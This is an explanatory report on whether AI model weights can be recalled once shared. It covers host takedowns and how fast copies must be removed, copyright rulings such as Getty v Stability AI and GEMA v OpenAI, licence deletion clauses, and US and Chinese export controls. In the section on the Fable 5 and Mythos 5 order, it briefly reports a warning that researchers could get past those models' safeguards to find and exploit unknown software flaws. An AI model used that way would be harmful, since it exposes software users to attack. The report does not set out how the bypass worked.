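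Hosting sites also copy models from one another even when no ban prompts it, because they want bigger collections. This accounts for 9,760 of the models in the study. A notice sent to one host will leave such copies online on other sites unless the hosts tell each other what they have removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Four uploaders who disliked the copying filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, hoping that moderators on stricter sites would delete any copies.

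Wang and colleagues also matched 3,928 models to the catalogue of Runware, a company that runs models for customers. Hugging Face runs models for visitors too, in its Spaces section. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that in June 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing tools there to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited checked their output.

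Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, then referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a French police reporting service. Hugging Face has more control over these models than over downloaded ones, because they run on its own service and it can switch them off.

Nvidia announced in 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, according to a company post that *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites. As owner, Nvidia would have the final say over how strictly the site removes models. It also sells the chips people use to run models, so it has a commercial interest in keeping most models easy to get.

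### How to make a host act

The DMCA, the American law that the studios used against DeCSS, also exempts a host from paying damages for a user's copyright infringement if, among other conditions, the host promptly removes the file once the owner complains. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires notice-and-takedown procedures, as Hawkins and colleagues note. Such rules give a host a reason to act on complaints but much less reason to search for copies itself. Officials could enforce a ban on distributing a model through similar notices, but they would have to send a new one after every re-upload unless the law also required hosts to keep the model off their sites.

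A host can remove files under its own terms of service without a law requiring it. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope, so moderation mostly happens after upload. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, while ModelScope has no documented scanning of its own, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). A malware scan doesn't detect what a model is for, but Hugging Face could also check uploads against a list of banned models when it scans them.

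Civitai, a more active host, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of minors in their study and thought the rule against them was well enforced. Wang and colleagues later put 1,105 models across the eight sites in a category for minors in sexual contexts. That category was not limited to photorealistic images, so both findings may be right.

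Hosts can also apply their terms unevenly. Hugging Face removed models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited a rule against impersonation without consent, which seems to cover Biden too.

Payment companies can get a hosting site to act faster than a regulator can, because a site that loses card payments may not survive. They don't have to hold a hearing or show that a particular file is illegal. This also makes their pressure imprecise, and Civitai ended up deleting innocent fan art along with pornography. They can't pressure a volunteer archive that takes no money.

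Model developers have some influence through their licences. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, as it announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

A host can also put a *gate* in front of a download, so that the developer or an independent body approves each person first. LLaMA's application form was such a gate, and the leak shows how gates can fail. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 per cent. After a leak, a gate can still keep out casual users who won't look for another copy. Hugging Face told NTIA that gates, warnings and removals together could drastically reduce a model's availability,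 which is plausible for its own site.

### How fast a host would have to remove copies

Suppose a government bans sharing a model but lets the 10,000 people who have it keep it. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of uploading it in a given month, they will upload an average of 10 copies a month. If hosts remove each copy after three days, or a tenth of a month, an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 copy will be online at any moment.

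The number of copies online varies around that average. If people upload independently of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that no copy is online is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *m* is the average. For *m* = 1 this is 37 per cent, so at least one copy is online 63 per cent of the time. To cut that to 5 per cent, the average would have to fall to about 0.051, and hosts would have to remove each copy within about 3.7 hours.

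| Time until removal | Average copies online | Share of time with at least one online |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 50 | Practically 100% |
| 3 days | 1 | 63% |
| 1 day | 0.33 | 28% |
| 4 hours | 0.056 | 5.4% |

Some of the Civitai models stayed on Hugging Face for roughly as long as the longest delay in the table. Cutting that delay to four hours would take automatic checks or moderators on duty at night.

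The average number of copies online is the number of holders, times each holder's monthly chance of uploading, times the months a copy stays up. If copies are removed after three days, a ban on possession would have to cut the number of holders from 10,000 to about 500 to reach the 5 per cent target, so 19 in 20 would have to delete the model. Those who obeyed would probably be people who were never going to upload it. A penalty for sharing could have the same effect if it cut each holder's chance of uploading to a twentieth.

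The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all ten uploads appeared on the same day each month, a copy would be online for only three days in 30, or 10 per cent of the time. If each uploader instead posted a copy as the last one disappeared, the ten uploads would cover the entire month. A Discord group like the one that saved Civitai's models could easily organise this.

Holders also differ in how likely they are to upload a model. The average "Celebrity" model on Civitai had about 430 downloads. If that many people held it, each had a 0.1 per cent monthly chance of uploading it, and each upload was removed after three days, the model would be online about 4 per cent of the time. Yet volunteers restored more than 5,000 of Civitai's models, because a few hundred of them were determined to do so. Closing such people's accounts and prosecuting organisers would prevent more of these re-uploads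 than persuading ordinary holders to delete their files.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of holders, but every upload lets new people download the model. Suppose 100 people download each copy in the three days before the host removes it, and 5 per cent of all holders delete theirs each month. Ten uploads a month then add 1,000 holders while 500 delete their copies, and the total doubles in about 14 months. If downloads come in steadily, removing copies after 36 hours halves the new holders to 500, just enough to replace those who delete theirs. A host that is much too slow to keep a model offline can therefore still stop the number of holders from growing.

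All of these figures are for a case in which every host removes copies equally fast. If one popular site ignores notices, a single upload there keeps the model available all the time, however quickly Hugging Face removes copies.

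## Copyright claims, licence terms and orders to delete a model

A hosting site can remove only the copies it hosts. A private party that wants to act against other copies needs a legal right to enforce. Someone whose photographs, songs or articles went into the training data can claim that the model infringes copyright, while the developer can rely on the licence it attached to the weights. With either claim, a court may order a known company to stop supplying a model, and occasionally to delete it, but neither claim is much use against people who cannot be identified.

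### Importing, possessing and selling under British law

Copyright is mainly a right to stop copying. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* also covers people who deal in copies that someone else made, and it already treats keeping and sharing those copies differently. These rules apply to an "infringing copy", such as a pirated DVD, and only to someone who knows or has reason to believe that it is one. The table summarises sections 22 and 23 of the Act, which a 2025 High Court judgment published by The National Archives quotes in full.

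| Act with an infringing copy | In business | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Importing | Infringes | Allowed for private and domestic use |
| Possessing | Infringes | Allowed |
| Selling or hiring out | Infringes | Infringes |
| Giving away | Infringes | Infringes only if it harms the copyright owner enough |

According to Brown's textbook *Contemporary Intellectual Property*, the criminal offences similarly cover possession only in the course of a business and with a view to infringing.

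Under section 99 of the Act, a copyright owner can also ask a court to order someone to hand over an infringing copy, but only if that person holds it in the course of a business. The section also covers articles "specifically designed or adapted" for copying a particular work. A person who holds such an article need not do so in the course of a business, but must know, or have reason to believe, that it has been or will be used to make infringing copies.

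A general image generator would not qualify under section 99, because nobody designed it to copy one work, but an adapter trained on a single character might. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) reports that Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI firms over generated images of the character. In theory, he could demand that someone who kept a Gruffalo adapter at home hand it over. A judge would first have to accept that a file is an "article" and that a character drawn many times is "a particular work". The order would also have to require deletion, because handing over a copy of a file leaves the original in place.

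The freedom to keep things at home protects people who download files less than people who buy pirated discs. Downloading a file makes a copy, because the Act treats storing a work electronically as copying, whereas buying a disc does not. If a model contained a photograph, a person who downloaded the model at home could infringe copyright directly, even without knowing the photograph was there. Keeping the file afterwards would not infringe.

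Running a model might infringe copyright, because the computer loads the weights into memory, which makes another copy. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips that let a PlayStation play copied games, the High Court held that a memory chip was an infringing copy while it held Sony's data, even if only for a fraction of a second. There is an exception for some temporary copies, but a home user could not be sure that it applies.

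### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's most important claim was that the company had copied millions of its pictures to train the model. Stability AI didn't deny copying pictures from Getty's library, but it had trained the model on computers outside the United Kingdom. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this fatal to the claim, which Getty dropped shortly before closing submissions.

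Getty also dropped a claim about the images that Stable Diffusion produced. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty says it did so because Stability AI had agreed to block the relevant prompts. Stability AI can block prompts on a service it runs, but not when people run the model on their own computers.

Getty's remaining claim relied on the rules against dealing in infringing copies. Under section 27, these rules cover an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article, that each download in Britain imported them, and that Stability AI distributed them through Hugging Face. The judge, Joanna Smith, had to decide whether weights can be an "article" and whether these weights were an infringing copy.

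Stability AI argued that an article must be a physical object, citing English cases which held that nobody can possess information as they possess goods. Smith replied that those cases concerned other areas of law. The Act does not define "article", so she looked at its definition of copying, which includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape. Courts normally apply an old statute to new technology of the same kind, and she held that the Act now covers cloud storage. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever people dealt in copies electronically.

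Although data in cloud storage sits on physical disks, a download moves no disk across the border, so Getty needed the file itself to count as the imported article. This part of the judgment is useful to anyone drafting a rule on weights, because it applies words written for goods, such as "import", "possess" and "distribute", to a file.

Getty lost on the second point. It argued that weights are an infringing copy if making them involved unlawful copying, even if they contain none of the pictures. Smith held that an infringing copy must have been a copy of the work at some point, even if only briefly. She distinguished the chip in *Sony v Ball*, which had held Sony's data, from the weights of Stable Diffusion, which she found had never held Getty's photographs.

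According to an expert witness, the image collection took up about 220 TB when downloaded, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 GB of weights in an early version of the model. The weights therefore could not store all the images, though they might store a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of training images, but Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its pictures, and it had no evidence that the model had memorised one. A photographer who could get her own picture out of a model would have a much stronger case.

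Smith also wrote that if she was wrong about the law, every British download would have been an import and Stability AI would have been distributing infringing copies through Hugging Face. There may have been millions of those downloads. A British company that kept the weights for its work would presumably have infringed too, once it had reason to believe they were an infringing copy, but a hobbyist could have kept them for private use.

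Smith excluded DreamStudio, Stability AI's image-making website, because the model ran on servers abroad and users never received it. So even if Getty had won its claim over the weights, Stability AI could have kept selling the model's output to British customers from abroad.

On 16 December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court, 2025). She thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy", and that the answer could affect software generally. In 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons announced the hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 23 November, Legal 500 still described the appeal as current.

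At the December hearing Smith also refused to attach a warning of punishment to a promise Stability AI had made to the court, partly because the company had already retired every version of the relevant models. Other people keep their copies when a company retires a model, as they did when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over a model that had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

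ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no texts, only numbers that reflect what they learned from the whole training set, and that users were responsible for the output. The court held that lyrics of that length could not have come out by chance, so the models must contain them. Storing them as numbers spread across the model still counted as reproduction, because people could get the lyrics back out. Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, allows copying for analysis, but the court did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model. OpenAI could still appeal the ruling.

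The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA argued in Munich that the weights contained the works at issue, which nobody claimed in London. The Munich court could therefore have accepted Smith's reasoning in the London case and still ruled for GEMA.

OpenAI ran these models on its own servers, so the court did not have to consider people who download weights, but its reasoning would cover them. If a model contains nine songs, each download or backup makes another copy of the songs. German law allows some private copies, though not from an obviously unlawful source, and companies generally can't use that exception. A copyright owner can demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies in the infringer's possession. Someone who has only stored a lawfully obtained model is safer than someone who copies it again, but may lose that advantage by backing up the file.

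Someone who holds the weights also has no simple way to remove the lyrics of nine songs from them. A company that runs the model as a service can filter the lyrics from its answers, but they remain in the model. A holder ordered to stop storing them might have to delete the whole model, so an order over a few pages of lyrics could stop the distribution of a model as large as Kimi K3. A German court can refuse to order disproportionate destruction, and a holder would have a good argument that deleting the whole model is disproportionate.

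Most holders could not know what their model had memorised. In Britain, the knowledge requirement would protect a company that kept a model that had memorised song lyrics, but only until somebody told the company about them. It would not protect the company from a claim that it had made a new copy. Fine-tuning or quantisation might make a model worse at reproducing lyrics, so a claimant would probably have to test each derivative model separately.

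In a related case pending before the EU's top court, one of the court's advisers suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That puts pressure on companies that run models for the public, but a person who only stores the weights produces no responses.

### American orders to destroy a model

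American copyright law gives an owner no general right to stop people possessing a copy, but a court can take away copies that an infringer has kept. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a court may impound suspected infringing copies during a case and order their destruction at the end. The section covers copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, as well as the means of making more, such as printing plates and master tapes.

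A newspaper could argue that weights which have memorised an article are a copy of it, or that weights which can output the article are like a printing plate. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that included its work. The law allows judges to order destruction but does not require it, and a judge might prefer damages or a filter for a model that millions of people use lawfully.

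Claimants may also prefer money to deletion of the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required it to destroy the downloaded files but not its models.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used headnotes (editors' summaries of court rulings) from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service to train a competing research tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not *fair use*, the American exception for certain uses of copyrighted works. According to Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026), the decision appears to be the first federal appeal ruling on using copyrighted material for AI training. It may help claimants show that a company trained a model unlawfully. To have the weights destroyed as a copy, they would still need to show that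 the weights contain the work, which Getty failed to do in London.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about this and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

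The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers. A 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to delete theirs. This is the closest of these orders to a recall, but a recall of this kind depends on the company knowing who received the material.

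Neither company had put its models online for anyone to download. Stability AI could not write to everyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, because it did not know who many of them were. An application form like LLaMA's would give a developer a list of the first recipients, but not of the people who later got the files from them.

An American court order generally binds only the defendant, its staff, and others who knowingly act together with it, so it would not bind a student in Ohio who independently downloaded the weights a year earlier. A copyright owner could sue the student separately if the download infringed copyright, but would first have to find him. Legal 500 similarly says that enforcement against people who use AI to copy protected works could be "practically impossible" because there are so many of them.

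### Licences that require deletion

A developer that publishes weights can try to keep some control over them through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 allows Meta to end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". On paper, this lets a private company ban individual users from possessing the model.

The licence is still a poor way to recall a model. Meta can end the agreement if a user breaches it, but not just because Meta regrets the release. Meta also can't check whether a user has deleted the files. As with its takedown notices over LLaMA, companies would probably be more likely to obey than hobbyists, partly because an employee might report a company that didn't.

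The licence is also unclear about whether a user must delete derivative models. It treats users as the owners of the changes they make to Llama, and the deletion clause mentions only the "Llama Materials". Meta defines these as its own model and documentation, including any portion of them. A fine-tuned model may still contain most of Meta's original weights, so Meta could argue that the user has to delete that too. The user could reply that the licence mentions derivative works by name elsewhere but not in the deletion clause.

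The deletion duty binds people who accepted the licence. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence so that the next recipient can accept it. If someone reposts the weights without the licence, people who get the model from that copy have not accepted it, and the duty does not bind them.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the US federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came with boxed software. The software included telephone listings, which the court assumed copyright did not protect. The licence bound the buyer because he had agreed to its terms. The court added that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy on the street, though any copyright would still limit what the finder could copy.

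Someone who downloads leaked or reposted weights is in much the same position as that finder. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can sue the downloader for copying them. If it doesn't, the developer has a contract with the first recipient but probably no claim against the downloader, except a trade-secret claim if the weights are still secret.

Some developers give up the power to end the licence. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants an "irrevocable" copyright permission. Mistral could later take down its own files, but people who followed the licence could go on using and sharing their copies.

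### Do weights have copyright?

It is doubtful that copyright protects weights. United States copyright requires a human author and a small amount of creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not make its listings protectable. The hundreds of millions of dollars a developer may spend training a model do not count towards copyright either.

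The argument for copyright in model weights is that people choose the training data, the model's design and the training settings, and these choices shape the weights. A photographer can likewise own the copyright in a picture without choosing the colour of each pixel. But she can see roughly what picture she will get, while no engineer can foresee the billions of numbers that an automated procedure sets during training, mostly to reduce the model's errors. The argument against protection seems stronger for the numbers themselves, but courts have yet to settle the question.

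Developers might have a stronger copyright claim in Britain. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer fits that description well, but would still have to show that a file of weights is the kind of work the Act covers. EU law has a separate right for databases, but it protects investment in collecting or checking existing data. The EU's top court held in 2004 that investment in creating the data does not count, which weakens developers' claims because training creates the weights.

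A model can therefore contain somebody else's copyrighted work without being copyrighted itself. In that case, a songwriter whose lyrics the model had memorised could sue people who copied the model, but the company that built it could not.

Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights matters less to hosting sites than to people with private copies. A site can usually avoid damages by obeying a copyright notice, so it has little reason to find out whether the copyright is valid. A person who has the file at home and ignores the same notice loses nothing unless the developer finds them, sues and wins on the copyright question.

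## Export controls and the exemption for published weights

Copyright owners can act only against people they can find, but a government can require official permission, called an *export licence*, before anyone sends a technology abroad. American export law controls many goods and files this way, but mostly lets people keep what they have. It also exempts most files that are already public, so it affects weights mainly before their release.

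### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations apply to nearly everything inside the United States, to American items wherever they are, and to some foreign products made with American technology, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Whether someone needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it, and what they will use it for.

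Sending or carrying an item out of the United States is an *export*. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a *re-export*, and a change of user or use within a foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. Sharing technology with someone inside the United States can also count as an export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a colleague who is a French citizen, she has *released* it, and the law treats this as an export to France unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

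This last rule, on *deemed exports*, covers technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write) but not object code (the version a computer runs). Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreign citizen access to weights probably counts as releasing technology.

The table shows how this would work for weights that need a licence for every foreign destination and that nobody has published.

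| Act | Gives another person a copy? | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the file at home in the US | No | No |
| Giving it to another American in the US | Yes | No |
| Giving it to a foreign colleague in the US | Yes | Yes, if weights are technology |
| Carrying it abroad on a laptop | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Storing it abroad with end-to-end encryption | No | No, if the holder meets the conditions |

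Export law differs from a ban on distribution. An American could give the weights to any other American but might break the law by taking her own copy abroad.

A distribution ban has to settle whether uploading a file to rented storage counts as distributing it to the storage company. Under the export rules, the upload is not an export if the file is unclassified, the owner encrypts it by an approved method, only the sender and the intended recipient get the key, and the owner does not deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. A distribution ban could treat encrypted backups the same way. This would not help someone who runs Kimi K3 on rented chips, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

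Export law restricts possession in one situation. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to store or use a controlled item that has been or will be exported if they know of a violation connected with it. The rule resembles the offence of keeping stolen goods, and it applies only while the item is controlled.

### When a file counts as published

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. Once a file counts as published, the regulations no longer apply, so people can send it abroad without a licence from BIS.

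Kimi K3's weights seem to qualify for the exemption. Moonshot has special terms for large firms that sell K3 as a service, but those terms don't restrict sharing the weights. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model probably did not qualify before they leaked, because only approved researchers could get them.

The exemption makes practical sense, since requiring a licence for one more copy achieves little when a foreign army can download the file from a website. But Congress and BIS can still control a published file, and the regulations already do so in two cases.

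The older case is encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Some of it remains controlled after publication unless the publisher meets extra conditions. These have been light since 2021, and a publisher generally has to notify the government only if the software uses non-standard encryption. The rules still contain an odd distinction from a time when they mattered far more. They exempt a printed book of encryption source code but may not exempt the same code on a disk.

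Under BIS rules, posting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is also an export, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking whether visitors' network addresses belong to foreign governments and making each visitor confirm that no government will use the software. A similar rule for weights would make a publisher responsible as soon as it offered the download, so officials would not have to prove that a foreigner had downloaded a copy.

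The other exception, added in 2020, covers gun files. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays under export control if someone posts it online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. This is why Defense Distributed, the company behind the Liberator pistol, turns away visitors from abroad. Under federal export rules, an American may keep the file and give it to another American, but generally needs a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

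BIS could therefore write a third exception for powerful model weights without forbidding anyone to keep a copy. The exception could also cover some copies of Chinese models, because the regulations apply to items in the United States wherever they came from. An American who had downloaded K3 might then need a licence to repost it publicly, while someone in Singapore with another copy might not.

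### Leaked weights

Section 734.7 does not specify whether the person who publishes a file must have permission. Under a literal reading, a leaked file counts as published once anyone can download it and pass it on. The State Department's separate rules for weapons data are stricter on this point, because one of their routes to public release requires prior government approval.

The literal reading would let a thief end export control by uploading what he stole. The judge who first banned DeCSS, the DVD decryption program, made the same objection about trade secrets. One can also argue from the text of section 734.7 that the file is not available "without restrictions", because the owner's licence may still forbid sharing. But a licence that thousands of downloaders have never accepted does not restrict them much in practice.

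The leaker has a weaker legal position than people who download the file later. Under section 734.15, anyone who uses a password or any other means to release controlled technology to themselves or someone else needs the same authorisation as an exporter. A foreign hacker who took controlled weights from an American server would therefore break the law before the file became public.

For everyone else, whether it is legally safe to keep the file depends on what counts as "published". If leaked weights count, the export controls no longer apply to them, and a person who downloads them after the leak can keep them. If they don't, General Prohibition Ten could apply to someone who stores the weights knowing that they left the country illegally. The exemption covers only unclassified material, so it would not apply to classified weights even if they leaked.

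### The control on closed weights

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and promoting openness. It judged open models by the danger they added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect and assess evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting some future models.

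In January 2025 BIS introduced an export control on closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published. The new category, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic), and exporting their weights to any country required a licence. A separate provision extended the control to weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. The control explicitly included fine-tuned and quantised versions.

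BIS exempted open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the control applied if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

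Suppose the open model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and the company adds *x* more. If the total includes the extra training, the company meets the 25 per cent test when *x* exceeds 0.25 × (10<sup>26</sup> + *x*), or about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company could therefore add up to a third of the original training before its private version needed a licence.

BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. A company that published a stronger model could therefore free its competitors' weaker closed models from control. This was sensible, because requiring a licence could hardly keep foreigners from getting an ability they could download from someone else.

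*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, correctly argues that the exemption left the control covering only a narrow class of models. The control was still useful because it covered other ways of transferring closed weights, such as a private sale or a move to a foreign data centre. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model will rarely publish it just to avoid needing a licence for such transfers.

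The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the January rule and told officials not to enforce it. Mondaq reported in July 2026 that BIS had never formally removed the rule and could start enforcing the control again without notice. The provision on foreign-trained weights was still in the regulations that August. Many accounts since the announcement, including the Harvard Law Review essay, have described the rule as gone. The Commerce Department planned to issue a replacement by 30 September 2026 that would formally rescind the old rule.

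### The order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access them. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

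Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* puts the letter at 5:21 p.m. and says Fable went offline the same day. A second letter on 26 June let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

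The legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and received answers, but not the weights. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

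The government's best argument may rest on *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. This can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring its file. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS doesn't treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

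The essay also calls the exemption for published material a "plausible out" for Anthropic. This seems optimistic, because Anthropic had not published the weights and subscribers to the service received only text.

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked within a day because customers had no copies of the weights. In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and share it. Evaluators at NIST, the American standards agency, judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. If officials had found a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.2 a week later, Z.ai could have shut down its service and deleted its uploads, but it could not have deleted other people's copies.

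### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters would need licences for the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training
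- at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights)
- a place in the world's top ten, judged by public rankings of performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four had passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a model might qualify by ranking highly in a narrow speciality.

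The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the parameter limit to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security if leaked. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, instead treats training data as a separate ground for control. This fits ChinaTalk's close reading of the draft, so the controls would probably cover K3 even if it wasn't trained on sensitive data.

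China's draft export controls would not cover weights that are already public. In official answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls would exclude technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. It promised automatic licences, with clearance on filing, for new open releases. Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) that the proposal does not by itself require foreign companies to stop using models they have downloaded.

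China's draft would also exempt selling answers from a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but not installing the model on a foreign customer's machines. The American letter to Anthropic treats hosted access in the opposite way. China's ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves the country, while American officials in June were worried about what foreigners could do with the model, even if it never left Anthropic's servers.

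A temporary requirement to register exports took effect immediately, before the catalogue was final. It covers licensing weights for use abroad, and the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro by 5 November. These cases suggest that registration did not stop open releases, though officials had good reason to process the first ones quickly.

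Licensing may not stay automatic. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what automatic licensing would mean in practice. If the ministry can refuse or delay a licence, it can stop a Chinese model from being published. A developer that expects this has reason to publish before the rule is final. Public comments closed on 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft.

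### Khawam's argument about chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". He advised the State Department on export controls and now works at the Law Reform Institute, according to his Just Security author page, *Joe Khawam*. The easiest way to test his claim is to ask who would have to obey a control at each stage of a model's life.

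A government has the most control over a model's weights before release, when a single company has them and can be stopped from publishing them. But this works only on developers within the government's reach. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only makes people get it elsewhere. NIST's evaluators found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap is typical, stopping one American release might delay foreign users by about six months, unless China stopped its own developers too. That could be enough time to repair the software flaws that a new model is good at finding, but it would help much less against a danger with no quick repair.

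After a model is released, BIS could require hosting sites to screen people who download it. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check their customers' identities, which would end open access and do little about misuse within the United States. Both points are fair. An American criminal could download the model legally, and one foreign user with an American accomplice could get a copy and repost it from a server abroad. Screening would still deter some people who would not go to that trouble, as takedowns do.

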